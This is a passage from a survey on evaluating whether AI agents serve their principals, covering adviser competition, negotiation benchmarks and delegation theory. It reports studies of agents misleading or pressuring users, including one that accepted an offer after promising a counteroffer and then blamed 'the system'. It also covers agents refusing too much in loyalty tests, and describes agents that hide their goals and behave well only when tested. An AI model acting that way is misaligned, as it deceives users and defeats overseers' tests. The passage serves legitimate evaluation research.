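These experiments show that a mixture of advisers' preferences can come closer to a user's than any one adviser's preferences do, but not that real providers would compete in the way the theorem requires. Small simulations of the competition, with up to six providers, supported the theory. The user always got at least the guaranteed payoff, and usually more. Adding a second provider helped considerably in most cases.

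Competition can't remove a bias that all the advisers share. If a patient would do best without any drug, either maker would lose a possible sale by saying so, and neither will say it if they care enough about sales. The guarantee also assumes that providers reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game. Finally, it assumes that the user can judge which adviser helps her most and draw the right conclusions from its advice, but a user who can do that may need less protection than most people.

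### Many users and personalised models

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users who want different things. If providers can offer each user a different model, they compete for each user separately. The result mainly requires that each provider's payoff is a sum of parts, each depending on one user's action, and that each user's payoff is close to a mixture of the parts that depend on her action. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned adviser who has the information that the relevant providers share.

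Without personalisation, the same condition allows a very bad equilibrium. Suppose two users each try to pick the one correct option out of twenty, or opt out. A user gets 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for opting out. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 opts out. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. Each provider must tell both users the same thing. If both providers say nothing, both users opt out and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that revealed the answer would get only 1/3, so both stay silent and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personalised models, provider 1 would inform user 1 and provider 2 would inform user 2.

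Providers that must offer everyone the same model can still serve all users well if each provider's payoff is a mixture of the users' payoffs and the provider can reveal everything it knows. This is a stronger condition, and a new user can undermine it. In one example, a single user gets the full payoff of 1. When a second user joins whom the provider prefers to keep uninformed, the provider tells both users nothing, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

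Collina and colleagues also checked both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of more models fitted the groups' opinions better, but some groups were still harder to match, especially people who described themselves as very conservative. Errors were about 30–40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. These figures are averages over questions, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error for any answer to any question, so the guarantees could be considerably weaker than the averages suggest.

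## What an agent's results show about whether it serves its principal

The guarantees about competing advisers assume that a user can judge which one helps her most. Often she can judge only by the results, and a bad result can have several causes that need different remedies.

Suppose Ana and Ben run firms, and each has an AI agent that arranges trade between the two firms. Each agent prepares for a large order or a small one without seeing what the other does. The table gives the principals' payoffs.

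| | Ben's agent: Large | Ben's agent: Small |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent: Large | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| Ana's agent: Small | *x*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents choose Small, so Ana and Ben get 2 each when they could have had 4. At least four explanations fit the behaviour of Ana's agent:

- It wants something else. If its training rewarded deals that drew no complaints, for instance, it may simply prefer small orders.
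- It is incompetent. It may have misread the payoffs, or it may pick whichever option comes last.
- It expected Ben's agent to choose Small. If *x* is 3, Large is worthwhile only if the other agent chooses it with probability above 2/3. When both agents have this doubt, each proves the other right.
- The game has no better equilibrium. If *x* is 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and Small is better for Ana whatever Ben's agent does.

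### Telling the explanations apart

Checking whether an agent made the best choice for its principal, given what the other agent did, doesn't prove much about whether it serves its principal. Both agents chose Small and pass the check, because against Small, Small earns 2 and Large earns 0. But an agent that always chooses Small, for whatever reason, would pass too. If Ana's agent had chosen Large and got 0, it would have failed, but it might only have been too optimistic about its partner.

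We learn more by changing the situation. We could replace Ben's agent with a program that Ana's agent knows will choose Large, or let Ana's agent choose for both sides and ask it for the highest total.

| Why Ana's agent chose Small | With a partner it knows will choose Large | Choosing for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers small orders | Small | Small |
| It can't work out the best choice | Unreliable | Unreliable |
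| It doubted its partner (*x* = 3) | Large | Large |
| The game has no better equilibrium (*x* = 5) | Small | Large |

Ana's agent has to know what the new partner will do. In ordinary cross-play, the agent gets a new partner without being told what to expect, so an agent that distrusts all strangers would keep choosing Small.

Different preferences and a lack of capability are the hardest causes of bad results to tell apart. An agent that always does the worst thing for its principal could be perfectly capable and want the opposite of what the principal wants, or it could share the principal's preferences and have no capability at all.

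Further tests can help distinguish a confused agent from one that prefers small orders. If we reorder the options or spell out the arithmetic, a confused agent should change its answers or improve, while an agent that prefers small orders should keep choosing them. These tests aren't decisive, because instructions can change a language model's aims as well as its understanding, as the explicit steps in Yadav and colleagues' experiment may have done.

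### Estimating the four measures from samples

Sourbut and colleagues asked how well an observer could estimate individual and collective alignment and capability from a sample of outcomes. Each observation lists every agent's choice and what every agent and principal got.

Alignment is fairly easy to estimate from a random sample of payoffs. The observer standardises the payoffs and compares them. For an agent and its principal, this means estimating the correlation between their payoffs, so a moderate sample can be enough even in a very large game.

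Capability is harder to infer because it requires comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved. Agents whose skill never changes may never produce the better or worse outcomes needed for the comparison. An observer who sees the agents only together also can't tell how well each would do alone, or vice versa. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that no payoff is negative, that the observer sees the agents both alone and together, and that the sample eventually covers everything they do in each setting.

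Even these assumptions give only upper limits. Collective capability is at most

(lowest average payoff observed) / (highest average payoff observed),

using outcomes in which the agents act together. For individual capability, the observer divides the agent's payoff by the best payoff seen against the same moves by the others, and takes the lowest such ratio.

These limits can be far too high. Suppose the two self-driving cars have a collective capability of 0. They average 3 when both take the motorway and 4 when they happen to take different routes, so an observer who sees both results gets an upper limit of 3/4. If the cars always take the motorway, the observer's limit is 3/3, which is consistent with perfect cooperation. Adding 100 to every payoff changes nobody's preferences, but it raises the 3/4 to 103/104.

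Sourbut and colleagues tested their estimates on 100 random games, ranging in size from 10 to 10,000 outcomes, and tracked the average error for each size. They found alignment far easier to infer than capability, and they leave open whether stronger assumptions would give better estimates of capability.

Alignment estimates can also be badly wrong if agents avoid the outcomes that would reveal misalignment. Suppose car 1 always takes the motorway while car 2 varies its route. When car 1 gets 3, its passenger gets 2, and when car 1 gets 6, its passenger gets 3. Their payoffs rise and fall together, so the estimated alignment is a perfect 1, although the true figure is 0.24. The estimate misses the passenger's preference for the beach because the car never goes there.

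### When nobody can read the agent's payoffs

Alignment looks easier to assess than skill here because the observer already has both sets of payoffs, which is a very strong assumption for real AI agents. A language model doesn't come with a list of how much it values each outcome. Its developer knows what the training rewarded, but the trained model may have different goals. Its own account of its goals may be wrong or dishonest, and inferring them from its choices requires knowing how capable it is. In practice, alignment may well be harder to assess than skill, since a developer can test skill on tasks with known answers.

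The principal's payoffs can be hard to observe too. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that profit alone doesn't capture everything people care about when they bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, without consulting them during the bargaining. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

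On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. The disadvantage of having Haiku became visible only when Anthropic swapped the agents and kept the people and goods the same.

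### Bargaining with a partner the evaluator understands

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the partner instead. In it, 13 language models bargained over a price with a simulated partner that follows fixed rules. The model knows its own limit, but not the partner's limit, urgency or temperament. The evaluators know all of these, and every model faces the same 1,800 situations, so differences in results come from the models. In a third of the negotiations no price suits both sides, so the model should walk away.

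The main score is the share of the available gain that a model wins for its side. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept 60, a price of 70 gives the buyer 30 of the 40 available, for a score of 0.75.

Almost all the models would have looked equally good if judged only by how many deals they completed. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 93% of the possible deals. But among those that closed at least 97%, the share won ranged from 0.52 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which closed the most deals, to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini won only 0.19, about half the share won by a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

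To find out why models fell short of an ideal bargainer, Zhang and colleagues gave them extra information. In one version a model received the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden traits, and in another it learned the traits themselves. Any improvement from the probabilities points to faulty inference, and any further improvement from knowing the traits shows how much uncertainty had hurt the model's results. Any remaining shortfall comes from acting badly on full information.

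GPT-4o-mini bargained badly even with full information, with 98% of its shortfall remaining. For Claude Opus 4.6, 18% of the shortfall came from faulty inference, 53% from missing information and 29% from poor use of full information. The 53% isn't entirely the model's fault, since no real negotiator can look up the other side's limit.

The models often failed to benefit from good information about their partners. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its partners but won only a middling share. All 13 models did worse when the partner's messages contained honest clues to its temperament than when they contained none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

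The benchmark assumes that each model is trying to get as much as possible for its side. A model that favored an even split as fairer would stop at half the gain even with full information, and the benchmark would count its shortfall as poor use of that information. The last category therefore mixes skill and preference, which were also the hardest explanations to separate for Ana's agent.

### Results that say more, and results that say less

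An agent that can refuse a contract should not accept one that loses it money, whatever its partner does. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between language models. The weakest of the nine models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. This suggests that the bad contracts resulted more from a lack of skill than from a different goal.

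The share of the gains an agent wins is limited evidence of how well it serves its principal, because the share also depends on the agent's role, its partner and its instructions. Google's best model kept 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller against other companies' best models. Liang and Xu also varied the patience assigned to each side in the prompts, which accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain.

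An agent can negotiate a good deal for its principal and still be dishonest with them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. In some, the agent received a written description of what its user wanted, while in others it could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal. Being able to consult a user raised that side's payoff by 13.7% on average, but agents misled or improperly pressured their users in 14.3% of these games. One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

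This conduct had almost no correlation with the payoff, so a user who looked only at the deal would have missed it. Rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another language model identified the incidents from the transcripts, based on what the agents did rather than why. Haiku is a small model, and some of its false reports may have resulted from confusion.

Loyalty tests can also reward agents for refusing too much, because an agent that refuses everything leaks nothing, even though it gets nothing done. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether 13 models stayed loyal to their principal when the other party pushed back. Some models refused too much. Special prompts and training reduced harmful disclosures but also increased unnecessary refusals.

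### Where better incentives don't help

Economics offers remedies for cases where an agent's goals differ from its principal's. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that systems in which a supervisor, human or AI, assigns tasks to AI agents have the two features of a classic principal-agent problem. The agents know things that the supervisor can't easily observe, and their goals may conflict with the supervisor's.

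In economics, moral hazard arises when an agent takes hidden actions, like an employee who slacks off unseen, and adverse selection arises when an agent hides relevant facts before an agreement, like a seller who conceals a used car's faults. Rauba and colleagues apply both ideas to AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. An agent might behave well only until people trust it with more autonomy. Such an agent could also defeat the tests for Ana's agent by choosing Large whenever it recognised a test.

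Their remedy is to change the rules or the rewards. In their example, a mine owner can't see how hard a worker works. The worker finds either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for the larger find provides a reason, and it raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

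In Cat and Dog, Ana and Ben share every point, but Ana's honesty doesn't help if Ben can't read her light. So hidden information can be a problem by itself even when agents report truthfully and their incentives fully match, contrary to what Rauba and colleagues say. Multiplying both players' points by ten wouldn't change their preferences or solve the problem.

Changing the rules can help such players even when changing their rewards can't. If a rule barred Ana from using the light, she would remove the wall and they would be sure to earn 5. The economic theory that Rauba and colleagues recommend covers rules as well as payments, so it is useful beyond the conflicts they have in mind. It would be a mistake to treat a bad result as proof of conflicting goals and respond only by changing the rewards.

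### Deciding whether to delegate

A principal who only has to decide whether to use an agent may not need a full diagnosis. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) weigh how well the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning which options and problems are open to it (*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference).

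To hand over every possible decision to an agent that shares her values and faces the same problems, a principal must trust its expectations completely. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a gamble to pay at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that much too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer that act too.

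Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her agent is far too timid, saying 60% when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. Whatever the price of a bet that pays $1 if it rains, she can still let the agent decide whether to buy it. At 50 cents, the agent buys only when rain is coming, so she gains 25 cents on average, compared with nothing if she decides for herself.

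But suppose someone offers her the bet for 90 cents only when the agent says 60%. She would accept and gain 10 cents for certain, while the agent would refuse. She can therefore trust the agent with ordinary bets on rain but not with every decision.

The options available to an agent can matter more than its values or beliefs. In another example, a principal can open any of three boxes, and her agent can open those and two better ones. They have the same values and beliefs, and neither opens a box that loses money on average. Her boxes bring in an average of 0.67 each, and the agent's five bring in 1.90 each. She should delegate, even if the agent keeps 1 per box for itself.

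Herrmann and colleagues reach the same answer with a score equal to the losses from errors minus the gains from correct decisions, so lower is better. The principal scores −0.11 and the agent −1.57. The score can mislead because it counts a missed gain as a loss even when passing it up was sensible. Suppose the principal has one box that always contains 1. Her agent has one that always contains 3 and another that is equally likely to contain 10 or −20. The agent leaves the risky box shut and averages 1.5 per box, compared with the principal's 1. But the agent scores 1 and the principal −1, so by this score she should not delegate. Comparing average payoffs avoids this error.

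Greater reach can also do harm. Herrmann and colleagues mention agents that can manipulate people or that end up in high-stakes automated negotiations their principals would never have faced. In a game, the problems an agent faces depend partly on the other players. If Ana would get less than 2 by arranging orders herself, her agent is worth using with Ben's agent even if she never learns why it didn't get her 4. Before using it elsewhere, she would need to know how it does with the partners it would have there.
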